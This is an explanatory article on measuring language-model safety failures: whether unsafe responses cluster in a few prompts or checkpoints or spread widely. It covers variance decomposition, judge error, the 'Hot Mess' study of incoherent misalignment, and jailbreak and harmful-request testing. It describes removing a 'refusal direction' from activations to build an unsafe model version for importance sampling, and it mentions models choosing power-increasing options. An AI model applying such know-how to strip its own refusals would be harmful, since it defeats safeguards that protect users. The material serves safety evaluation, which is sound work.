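# Whether unsafe model behaviour is concentrated in a few prompts or checkpoints or spread widely

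## Two ways to reach the same failure rate

Developers of large language models test them for safety by sending a set of prompts and counting the unsafe responses. They usually report a failure rate, which is the share of all sampled responses, over a stated set of prompts and models, that a judge marks as unsafe. Because this rate is an average, it doesn't show where the failures come from. They may be concentrated, with a small share of the prompts, model versions or products built on the model accounting for most of them, or spread, with most sources contributing at similar rates.

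Two models can both have a 1% failure rate on the same 1,000 prompts but fail in different ways. Model A always gives an unsafe response to 10 of the prompts and never to the other 990. Model B has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe response to each prompt. A tester who collects one response per prompt will count exactly 10 failures for A and about 10 for B (between 4 and 16 in roughly 96% of runs). A count of 10 is therefore not enough to tell which model produced it. Reading the failed prompts doesn't help much either, because someone looking for a pattern in B's failures will probably find one.

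A second run distinguishes A from B. A fails on the same ten prompts, and B fails on about ten new ones. The chance that B fails twice on a given prompt is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Over 1,000 prompts, the expected overlap between B's two runs is therefore 0.1 prompts, and about nine times out of ten no prompt fails in both. After 100 runs, B will have failed on about 634 different prompts, compared with the same ten for A.

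The two models differ in their per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt is unsafe. This probability is 1 on ten prompts and 0 on the rest for A, and 0.01 on every prompt for B. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk.

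The same complaint about averages comes up in tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper proposes running each task several times and scoring its consistency, from 0 for a task that succeeds half the time to 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails. That score would barely separate A from B in the present example, though. A gets 1 and B gets 0.96, because a model that is safe 99 times in 100 already counts as very consistent.

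### Why the difference matters

Someone who knows A's ten prompts can block them or train the model to refuse them, though a useful patch also has to cover the similar prompts that will appear outside the test. B has no such list, and blocking the ten prompts that failed yesterday removes 1% of its failures. The developer has to change the model as a whole or put a safeguard over all traffic, such as a filter that checks every response before the user sees it.

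The two models can also get different test results if the test leaves out all of A's ten prompts. Suppose a test uses 500 of the 1,000 prompts and none of A's ten. A passes however often the tester repeats the test, while B has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in a single run. But 500 prompts picked at random would leave out all ten only about once in a thousand tries. A is more likely to pass because of a systematic gap, for example if its ten prompts are all in a language or format that the test's writers did not think of.

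If users draw prompts at random from the 1,000 and get one response to each, concentration makes no difference: the first failure takes 100 messages on average with either model. The models differ when prompts are repeated. An attacker who finds one of A's ten failing prompts can share it with anyone and it will work, while retrying any of the other 990 never will. Any prompt can work against B, and 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success.

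Jones and colleagues define separate measures for these situations. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of *n* prompts once. With the threshold at one half, A has a behaviour frequency of 1% and B of zero, yet over 1,000 random draws from the prompt set the aggregate risk is above 99.99% for both. A developer therefore needs both measures to detect B's failures and distinguish them from A's. No real model is as tidy as A or B, and later sections show per-prompt failure probabilities ranging from far below one in a thousand to near certainty.

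### How a model comes to give a response

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as a stage in which developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no safety training. In post-training, developers refine the base model by showing it examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (reinforcement learning). Most of a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. Anyone with access to the weights can train the finished model further on their own data, which produces a fine-tune. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during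 training.

Developers can train many models from one set of weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute used a single 7-billion-parameter base model to produce a version that reasons at length (Think), one for ordinary conversation (Instruct) and several that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (RL-Zero). It also released the intermediate checkpoints. For the larger 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, compared with about 9 days for post-training. This difference shapes much of the evidence in this field, because researchers can repeat a fine-tuning run twenty times to see how much the failure rate varies, but hardly anyone can repeat a pretraining run.

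Pretraining, post-training, fine-tuning and sampling each involve random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and each stage has its own. A result "over five seeds" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of seed the researchers varied.

Sampling is the last step. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature divides every raw score before the conversion, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy case with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The fourth token has a probability of 1.9% at temperature 1, 0.08% at temperature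 0.5 and 7.9% at temperature 2. If that token opens a harmful answer and the other three open a refusal, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes failure about a hundred times more likely without any change to the model's weights.

At temperature 0 the software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). In principle, each prompt then either always fails or never fails, so every model looks like A. This results from the setting and doesn't show how the same model behaves at the temperature its users get. In practice, responses to the same prompt can still vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that developers choose, which they can switch off, from the randomness of the computing system, which persists at temperature 0. Testers also do not always control the settings. The tests in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026)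 requested greedy decoding, but 33 models did not use it. A tester who collects one response per item from such a model cannot know whether it is reliably or only occasionally wrong. A further 25 models did not accept a sampling seed.

A judge, sometimes a person but more often another language model, then decides whether the response is unsafe. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would have given a different failure rate. Judges also make mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one author scored 200 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The judge flagged 76% of the responses that the author marked as failures, and the author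 agreed with 81% of the judge's failure labels.

Such errors can falsely produce either pattern. If a judge marked a random 1% of harmless responses as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would look like B. The results would look something like A if the judge always misread answers on one topic.

### The levels at which failures can cluster

The example of A and B compares prompts, but failures can also be concentrated at other levels. The table lists these levels from narrowest to broadest, starting with a single response.

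| Level | What varies | What concentrated failures would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled response | The random draws, with prompt and model fixed | Nothing to find: an unlucky draw, with no lasting source behind it |
| Prompt | The exact wording of a request | A few wordings fail nearly every time |
| Prompt family or scenario | The request or situation behind many wordings | One topic or situation fails however people phrase it |
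| Checkpoint | The moment in training at which the developer saved the weights | One saved version fails much more than its neighbours |
| Fine-tune | The data used for further training | Models trained on one dataset fail, their siblings do not |
| Base model | The pretraining run | All descendants of one base model share a weakness |
| Deployment context | Standing instructions, tools, filters, users | One product fails, others built on the same model do not |

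Failures can be concentrated in a few prompts but spread evenly across checkpoints, or the reverse. Suppose the developer of A saved five checkpoints and all five fail on the same ten prompts. Then 1% of the prompts account for all the failures, but each checkpoint contributes exactly a fifth of them, so going back to an earlier checkpoint would not help. Now suppose a different developer has five checkpoints. Four never fail, and the fifth fails on 5% of responses to any prompt. The overall failure rate is again 1%, but patching individual prompts would not help, while withdrawing the fifth checkpoint would remove all the failures.

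Failures can likewise be spread across many prompts but concentrated in one family of prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors occurred in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Someone who sorted those errors by exact wording could think they were scattered, even though most involved the same fraction. These are arithmetic errors, not unsafe responses, but grouping safety failures at the wrong level can mislead in the same way.

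Deployment context is the hardest level to recreate in a laboratory because it includes everything that surrounds the model in a product. One part is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for one experiment, reasoning that an instruction to act as a health assistant, for instance, might make a model more likely to choose options that increase its own power.

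### Which prompts, and in what proportion

A failure rate also depends on the prompt distribution, meaning which prompts are counted and how often each appears. Suppose A's ten bad prompts ask for help with fraud. They make up 1% of the test, but if such requests are only one in 100,000 of the messages real users send, A's failure rate in use is 0.001%. If instead one of the ten grows to a tenth of all messages, the rate is at least 10%. B's rate stays at 1% under any mixture of the 1,000 prompts. So the more concentrated the failures are, the less reliably a failure rate measured on one mixture predicts the rate on another.

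B's steadiness, too, is established only for prompts like the ones in the test. If all 1,000 were harmful requests, the 1% is very weak evidence of how B handles questions about recipes or tax forms. Most safety tests have this problem by design. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), describes the usual test prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs, which developers choose because they are likely to produce failures. One of OpenAI's own test sets consists of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared scores on that set with actual use, for kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in use had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. The scores had moved in the same direction as the frequency in 54% of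 cases, about what chance would produce.

Testing on harmful requests still makes sense when compute is limited. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a fair chance of producing a failure because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance, and they did not have enough compute to check their estimates on failures that rare. Sampling from past traffic gets closer to ordinary use, but it assumes that future users will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues make that assumption in their forecasts and note that it can fail in practice, since attackers may adjust their prompts to the model they are attacking.

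## Splitting a failure rate into its sources

We can state the difference between models A and B mathematically. Fix a set of prompts and how often each one appears, and let p(x) be the probability that a model fails on prompt x. The failure rate, m, is the average of p(x) over the set, weighted by how often each prompt appears. Score each response 1 if the judge marks it unsafe and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores, meaning their average squared distance from m, is always m(1 − m). At a 1% failure rate, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for any model, including A and B.

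The law of total variance splits this number into two parts:

m(1 − m) = variance of p(x) between prompts + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) within prompts

The between-prompt part is large when the model fails much more often on some prompts than on others. The within-prompt part is the random variation across repeated samples of the same prompt. For A, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so p(x)(1 − p(x)) is zero for every prompt and all of the 0.0099 is between-prompt variance. For B, p(x) is the same for every prompt, so all of the variance is within prompts. The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt part divided by the total, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B.

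Model C fails 10% of the time on 100 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the other 900, so its failure rate is again 1%. The average of p(x)² is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and subtracting m² = 0.0001 leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.0009. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.0009 / 0.0099, or about 0.09.

The intraclass correlation measures how well one failure predicts another on the same prompt. If a prompt has failed once, the chance that it fails again is the average of p(x)² divided by m, which is 10% for C. For any model, this chance equals m plus the intraclass correlation times (1 − m).

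It is a poor measure of concentration, though. C's value of 0.09 is close to B's, but fixing each model's worst 100 prompts would remove all of C's failures and only a tenth of B's. The top share measures this directly, as the fraction of all failures that comes from the worst 1% or 10% of prompts. The gap between the two measures is as wide as possible for a fourth model, D, which fails 1% of the time on ten prompts and never on the rest.

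| Model | Failure rate | Intraclass correlation | Chance that a failed prompt fails again | Share from worst 1% of prompts | Share from worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 prompts always fail | 1% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B: every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 0 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| C: 100 prompts fail 10% of the time | 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| D: 10 prompts fail 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

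The intraclass correlation cannot exceed the highest per-prompt failure probability. So if even the worst prompt rarely produces a failure, the correlation will be small no matter how few prompts account for the failures.

### What one response per prompt hides

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random and collects one response to each. Every response then has the same chance m of being unsafe, whether the model is A, B or C. A million prompts would give a very precise estimate of m but no information about how m splits into its sources. With one response per prompt, the tester can estimate the split only by grouping similar prompts and treating them as repeats of each other, which assumes that they share a failure probability.

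Sampling one response per prompt also makes spread failures look concentrated, since one run of B looks just like a run of A. Sampling a few responses per prompt reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With ten responses per prompt, B produces about 100 failures, which fall on about 96 different prompts. The worst 10% of prompts then seem to account for all the failures, and the worst 1% for about 14%, when their true shares are 10% and 1%.

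Safety testers commonly use one response per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared such single responses with labels based on many samples. The two agreed 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. One response is still too few to split a failure rate into its sources, because the label reflects only how the model usually responds to a prompt. A prompt that fails one time in ten is labelled safe, and a single response will match that label 90% of the time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, but three samples from one of C's bad prompts will show no failure 73% of the time.

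### Several responses, and how to correct for luck

With k responses per prompt, the observed failure rates vary because the prompts differ and because each rate is based on only k draws. On average, the variance of the observed rates equals the true between-prompt variance plus the within-prompt variance divided by k. A tester can estimate the within-prompt variance from disagreement among responses to the same prompt, divide it by k, and subtract the result. Without this correction, B with k = 10 would show an average between-prompt variance of 0 + 0.0099/10 = 0.00099, slightly more than C's true between-prompt variance of 0.0009.

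The number of responses to collect per prompt depends on which models the test has to tell apart. Two are enough to tell A from B but nearly useless for telling B from C, because C will fail twice on an average of one prompt and B on an average of 0.1 prompts. With ten responses per prompt the difference is clear, because C will fail at least twice on about 26 prompts and B on about four.

Each repeat also has to be a new response from the model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI judges to score the same answers three times, but at first 99.8% of the repeated requests returned byte-identical copies because the service relaying them was storing old replies and sending them again. Anand discovered this from the response identifiers. In a safety test, the same fault would make every model look like A.

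Top shares need a different correction, because picking the worst prompts also picks those that failed often by chance. A tester can correct for this by choosing the worst prompts using half of the responses and scoring them on the other half. Suppose there are 20 responses per prompt. For B, the ten worst prompts on the first ten responses will fail about 14% of the time on those responses and about 1% of the time on the rest. For C, the ten worst will fail about 28% of the time in the first half and 10%, their true rate, in the second. If anything, this method understates the top share, since the half used for choosing may miss some of the prompts that really are worst.

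Shrinkage is an alternative that uses all the data at once. A hierarchical model assumes that the values of p(x) come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from every prompt, and pulls each prompt's observed rate towards the overall mean, more strongly when the prompt has fewer responses. Many analysts choose the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1; *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses it to forecast the success of repeated attacks. With ten responses per prompt, a beta distribution with C's mean and intraclass correlation puts each estimate halfway between the observed rate and 1%. A prompt that failed three times in ten gets 15.5% instead of 30%, but its true rate is 10%. The estimate is still too high because C's prompts are of two distinct kinds, a pattern that no beta distribution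 matches.

Hierarchical models are most useful when a test has several layers, such as responses within prompts and prompts within hazard categories. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies Bayesian versions of these models to such tests. Bayesian estimates give a range of plausible values with probabilities attached, which matters when a test is expensive and each category has only a few results. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses the approach in a safety study where human raters scored how harmful responses were on a five-level scale. The analysis gave every prompt and every rater its own effect, so that a harsh rater would not make a prompt look dangerous.

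Repeating prompts has a cost, because the same budget could buy new ones. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, worked out the variance of an average score over n prompts with k responses each. It is the within-prompt part divided by nk, plus the between-prompt part divided by n. For C with 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the failure rate is 0.31 percentage points with one response per prompt and 0.13 with ten, and no number of extra responses will get it below 0.095. Spending the same 10,000 responses on 10,000 different prompts gives about 0.10. A tester who only wants the failure rate should therefore use new prompts, while one who wants to know where the failures come from has to repeat some. (If the 1,000 prompts are the only ones of interest, the between-prompt term drops out and repeats are as good as anything.)

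Zhang and colleagues collected 50 responses per prompt from four open models on four capability benchmarks. Intraclass correlations calculated from their published standard errors range from roughly 0.2 (Ministral 8B on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning) to 0.8 (Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam). These correlations are for wrong answers, at error rates mostly between 5% and 70%, so they can't be used to estimate the correlations for rare unsafe responses.

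### Prompts, wordings, models and judges together

A tester can also vary several things at once by sending each prompt in several styles of wording to several models, sampling several responses, and having several judges score every response. The design is crossed if every combination occurs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, splits the variance from such a design into a component for each factor, a component for each interaction (where one factor's effect depends on another), and leftover noise. For example, a judge who is strict about everything adds to the judge component, while one who misreads answers to certain prompts adds to the prompt × judge component.

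The uncertainty each component adds to the overall failure rate is proportional to the component's size divided by the number of separate cases the test averages over. The divisor is the number of prompts for the prompt component, and the number of prompts times the number of judges for the prompt × judge component.

| Component | Example | Its effect on the overall rate shrinks with more |
|---|---|---|
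| Prompt | Certain requests fail more often with every model | Prompts |
| Wording | A terse style raises failures on all requests | Wordings |
| Model or training seed | One fine-tune fails more on everything | Models or seeds |
| Judge | One judge is stricter throughout | Judges |
| Prompt × model | One model fails where its siblings are safe | Prompts, models |
| Prompt × judge | One judge misreads answers to certain prompts | Prompts, judges |
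| Model × judge | One judge is lenient towards one model | Models, judges |
| Sampling | The luck of the draw | Prompts, wordings, models, samples |

More samples help only with the last row of the table. The table applies to the overall rate. If the aim is to find out how much prompts differ, the prompt component is the quantity of interest, and adding prompts doesn't correct for a judge who misreads some of them. Only more or better judges can separate bad prompts from misread ones.

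*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three AI judges labelled 141 usable prompt-and-response pairs, drawn from 36 prompts and four models. About 94% of the labels were "safe". Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, differences between pairs in the same hazard category for 20.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular pairs for 16.7%. Another 12.4% came from judges responding differently to the wording of their instructions. The effect of that wording on all judges together and the effect of asking a judge the same thing again each accounted for less than 0.5%.

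Messing projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

The responses were fixed, so "wording" here means the wording of the judge's instructions, not the user's request, and repeats are new verdicts on the same response. Each pair combines a prompt, a model and one sampled response, so the 20.8% does not show how much of the variation is due to prompts. The pair-to-pair variation that depended on the judge was about four-fifths as large as the variation within hazard categories that all judges shared, so a tester using a single judge would find many "bad prompts" that a different judge would not.

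The tiny effect of wording seems to conflict with *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). In that study, one judge, a Claude Sonnet model, was given 12 versions of its instructions, and the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, versions that differed only in surface phrasing moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points on average. But a study with a single judge can't separate an effect on all judges from an effect on that one, and Messing's 12.4% is the second kind of effect. The gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results also looks more dramatic than a variance share. Both studies are about safety labels and suggest that a failure rate from one judge with one set of instructions is much less certain than its sample size implies.

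Anand studied quality benchmarks rather than safety ones, but the result applies to both. He had nine judges score 42 systems and measured how reliably the scores distinguished the systems, on a scale where 0.8 is the usual standard. With one judge, adding test questions raises reliability only up to a limit, because some judges favour some systems and more questions don't correct for that. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench the limit was 0.60, or 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current judges. Having judges choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the limit to 0.99, though the answer shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. A developer comparing the failure rates of two checkpoints faces an equivalent risk, because the judge may be more lenient towards one checkpoint's style of refusal.

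A variance component is also hard to estimate reliably from a few cases. A study may have thousands of prompts but only three judges or five checkpoints. If checkpoint failure rates follow a bell curve, their true standard deviation might be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five checkpoints. Once each checkpoint's rate is measured precisely, adding prompts doesn't narrow that range much. Counting checkpoints or models as separate cases also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful when they share weights.

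### Choices that change the answer

Analysts often model failures on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a rise from 1% to 2% is a large change and a rise from 50% to 51% is a small one. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) used this scale for jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request it normally refuses, and found a between-prompt variance of 3.67. The within-prompt variance on this scale is conventionally set at 3.29, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.53, ignoring differences among participants.

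The equivalent of that 0.53 on the probability scale depends on how often a typical prompt succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, a log-odds variance of 3.67 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.38 in probabilities. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the correlation is about 0.2. Two papers could therefore correctly report 0.53 and 0.2 for the same data. The choice of scale matters less when failures are common. When Messing refitted his results for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam on which accuracy was about 84%, the share due to questions within a category stayed near 72%, and the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

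**Related prompts.** Test sets often contain many variations on a few ideas. If 1,000 prompts form 100 families of ten, and the correlation between results within a family is 0.5, the set gives about as much information as 182 independent prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, took four sets of attacks, grouped the prompts in them by similarity of meaning, and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method infers the groups from the text, whereas HiBayES relies on the tester to supply them.

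The correction also turns the result from a rate per prompt into a rate per kind of attack, because it gives each family of prompts equal weight. This lowered one model's estimated success rate on a set of terminal-code attacks from 31% to about 25%. The method assumes that all prompts in a family have the same failure probability, so it can't detect a single bad wording among nine harmless ones.

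The same problem affects models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 entries on a capability leaderboard and noted that many are fine-tunes or merges of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes any conclusion look more precise than it is.

The intraclass correlation depends on which prompts are pooled. Suppose every prompt in one family fails 1% of the time and every prompt in another fails half the time. The correlation is 0 within each family, but 0.32 when the two are pooled in equal numbers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes this effect in capability tests, where pooling tasks can give a higher correlation than any single task has. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers trust a gain in an agent's accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves.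 The pooling effect is a reason for caution about this recommendation, because adding some very easy and very hard tasks to the test would raise the correlation without making the agent any more consistent.

Judge errors affect different components depending on whether they recur on the same prompts. Suppose a judge flags a random 1% of model C's safe responses. The measured failure rate roughly doubles to 2%, the intraclass correlation falls from 0.09 to about 0.045, and the share of failures from the worst 10% of prompts falls from 100% to 55%. If the judge instead makes errors on the same prompts every time, those errors add to the between-prompt part, and taking more samples makes the result look more certain without removing them.

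Prompts that seem to fail every time are especially suspect for this reason. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 maths questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while giving consistent answers, and found that 44% had a wrong answer key or ambiguous text. In a safety test, a person should likewise start by reading the prompts with the highest failure rates. Extra AI judges help if they make different mistakes. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, so a panel from one family is less independent than its size suggests.

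The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework that estimates a judge's reliability together with the main result of a test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides ways to correct averages and their confidence intervals for judge error. To split a failure rate into its sources, a tester needs not only a correct average but also to know whether the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the prompts or recur on the same ones.

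### The "hot mess" study

The best-known attempt to divide AI failures into systematic and random ones is *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the errors are entirely systematic and 1 if they are entirely random.

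For a safe-or-unsafe outcome and squared error, a prompt's squared bias is p(x)² and its variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which add up to p(x). Error-incoherence is therefore 1 minus the chance that a failed prompt fails again. It is 0 for A, 0.90 for C, and 0.99 for both B and D.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were two multiple-choice exams, a coding benchmark and a set of safety questions about attitudes such as a wish to survive. On every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues also split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence at similar accuracy.

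Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the paper calls the latter trend noisy. In a separate experiment on small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. Averaging several answers lowered the variance in proportion to their number but didn't change the bias. The same would hold for safety failures. Taking the majority verdict of three attempts would reduce B's failure rate from 1% to about 0.03% but leave A's unchanged. Majority voting is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

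RobertM sharply criticised the paper in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He argued that its measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model that hardly ever errs scores as highly incoherent if its variance is tiny but somewhat larger than its bias, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. He also objected that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments, and that a small model's inability to hit a target is not evidence about what a capable model would aim for.

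The team accepted part of this criticism. In a reply, it agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of task length the most robust finding. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, still defended the broader inference, arguing that it would be much better if a model's remaining errors were mostly variance.

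*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding on length itself. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer responses would then scatter more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answers them. The median split doesn't rule out this explanation, since it compares long and short responses to the same question. The correlation between length and scatter looks solid, but its cause is unsettled. The evidence on unsafe behaviour is weaker still, because it comes from questionnaire items rather than harmful requests or actions. The open-ended version of those items had no right answer to measure bias against, so the study could report only how much the answers varied.

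Even with perfect data, error-incoherence would not show whether failures are concentrated. An error is "systematic" here if the model repeats it when it gets the same question again, whether or not it makes the error on other questions. Model A fails on 1% of prompts and is entirely systematic, but so is a model that fails every time on every prompt. Likewise, B and D both fail erratically and score 0.99, although B's failures are spread over 1,000 prompts and D's all come from ten. To tell such models apart, a tester has to keep the results for each prompt separate.

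## Asking the same prompt many times

The most direct way to measure a per-prompt failure probability is to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the failures. Angell and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests, none containing a jailbreak, from StrongREJECT, a public safety test set. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The team sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each of five open models at temperature 1, about 15.7 million responses in all, which is more than most testers can afford. For comparison, they also collected one greedy response per request.

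| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 100 | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | not tested | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | not tested | 17.9% |

(The figures for 100 responses come from a separate test on 100 of the requests.)

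For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of prompts that drew a harmful response rose from five to about 232. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 responses per prompt, and to more prompts after that. Some of the rise from the first column to the last comes from the change in temperature rather than the number of attempts, since greedy decoding produces only the likeliest response.

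### What a count of failing prompts hides

Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once on three-quarters of the prompts, but that count doesn't show how widely its failures are spread. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses on average has a 63% chance of being counted in this test, while a prompt that always fails is certain to be counted and produces 10,000 times as many failures. The count also grows as the test runs longer. Sampling at temperature 1 gives every token some probability, so with enough responses nearly every prompt would fail eventually with any of these models.

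The share of prompts that fail at least once doesn't determine how concentrated the failures are, as two invented distributions show. In the first, 74% of prompts each fail 0.16% of the time and the rest never fail. In the second, 5% of prompts each fail half the time, 69% each fail 0.09% of the time, and the rest never fail. Both would match Llama-3.1-8B's results, in which about 11% of prompts failed at least once within 100 responses and 74% within 10,000. The worst 10% of prompts account for about 14% of failures in the first distribution and 98% in the second.

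The paper plots the individual probabilities but doesn't list them, so the true top share could be anywhere in that range. The few values it prints make the even distribution look unlikely. For two randomly chosen requests and three models, the estimated probabilities range from zero to 0.0002, and most are below one in a million.

A judge's mistakes matter far more when we count prompts that fail at least once than in an ordinary test. If the judge wrongly flagged a random one in 10,000 refusals, even a perfectly safe model would seem to fail at least once on 63% of prompts after 10,000 responses to each. About 82% of Olmo's prompts had no flagged response in 10,000, so random errors on its refusals can't be much more common than one in 50,000. The judge may still make more mistakes on other models, especially on answers that only partly refuse.

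### Estimating rare failures with an unsafe version of the model

Collecting 10,000 responses per prompt is too expensive for routine testing, and it still can't measure a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore turned to importance sampling, a long-established method for estimating rare events. The idea is to draw samples from a source in which the event is common and then correct for the difference. Their source was an unsafe version of the model under test, and the procedure had five steps:

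1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average its internal activations over each group, and take the difference. This gives a "refusal direction". Removing part of it while the model generates text makes refusals rarer.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by using the unsafe version only for the opening tokens of each response.
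3. Try different settings on 10% of the requests and choose the ones expected to give the steadiest estimates.
4. Draw 1,000 responses per request from the chosen version and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
5. Give each harmful response a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Add up the weights and divide by 1,000.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses are harmful and that each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model (these numbers are invented). Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 responses gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 1,000 responses from the original model instead, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

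The estimates mostly matched those from the 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked on harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most where the misbehaviour was rarest. But it needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The estimate will also be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version hardly ever does, because most runs will contain no example of that failure.

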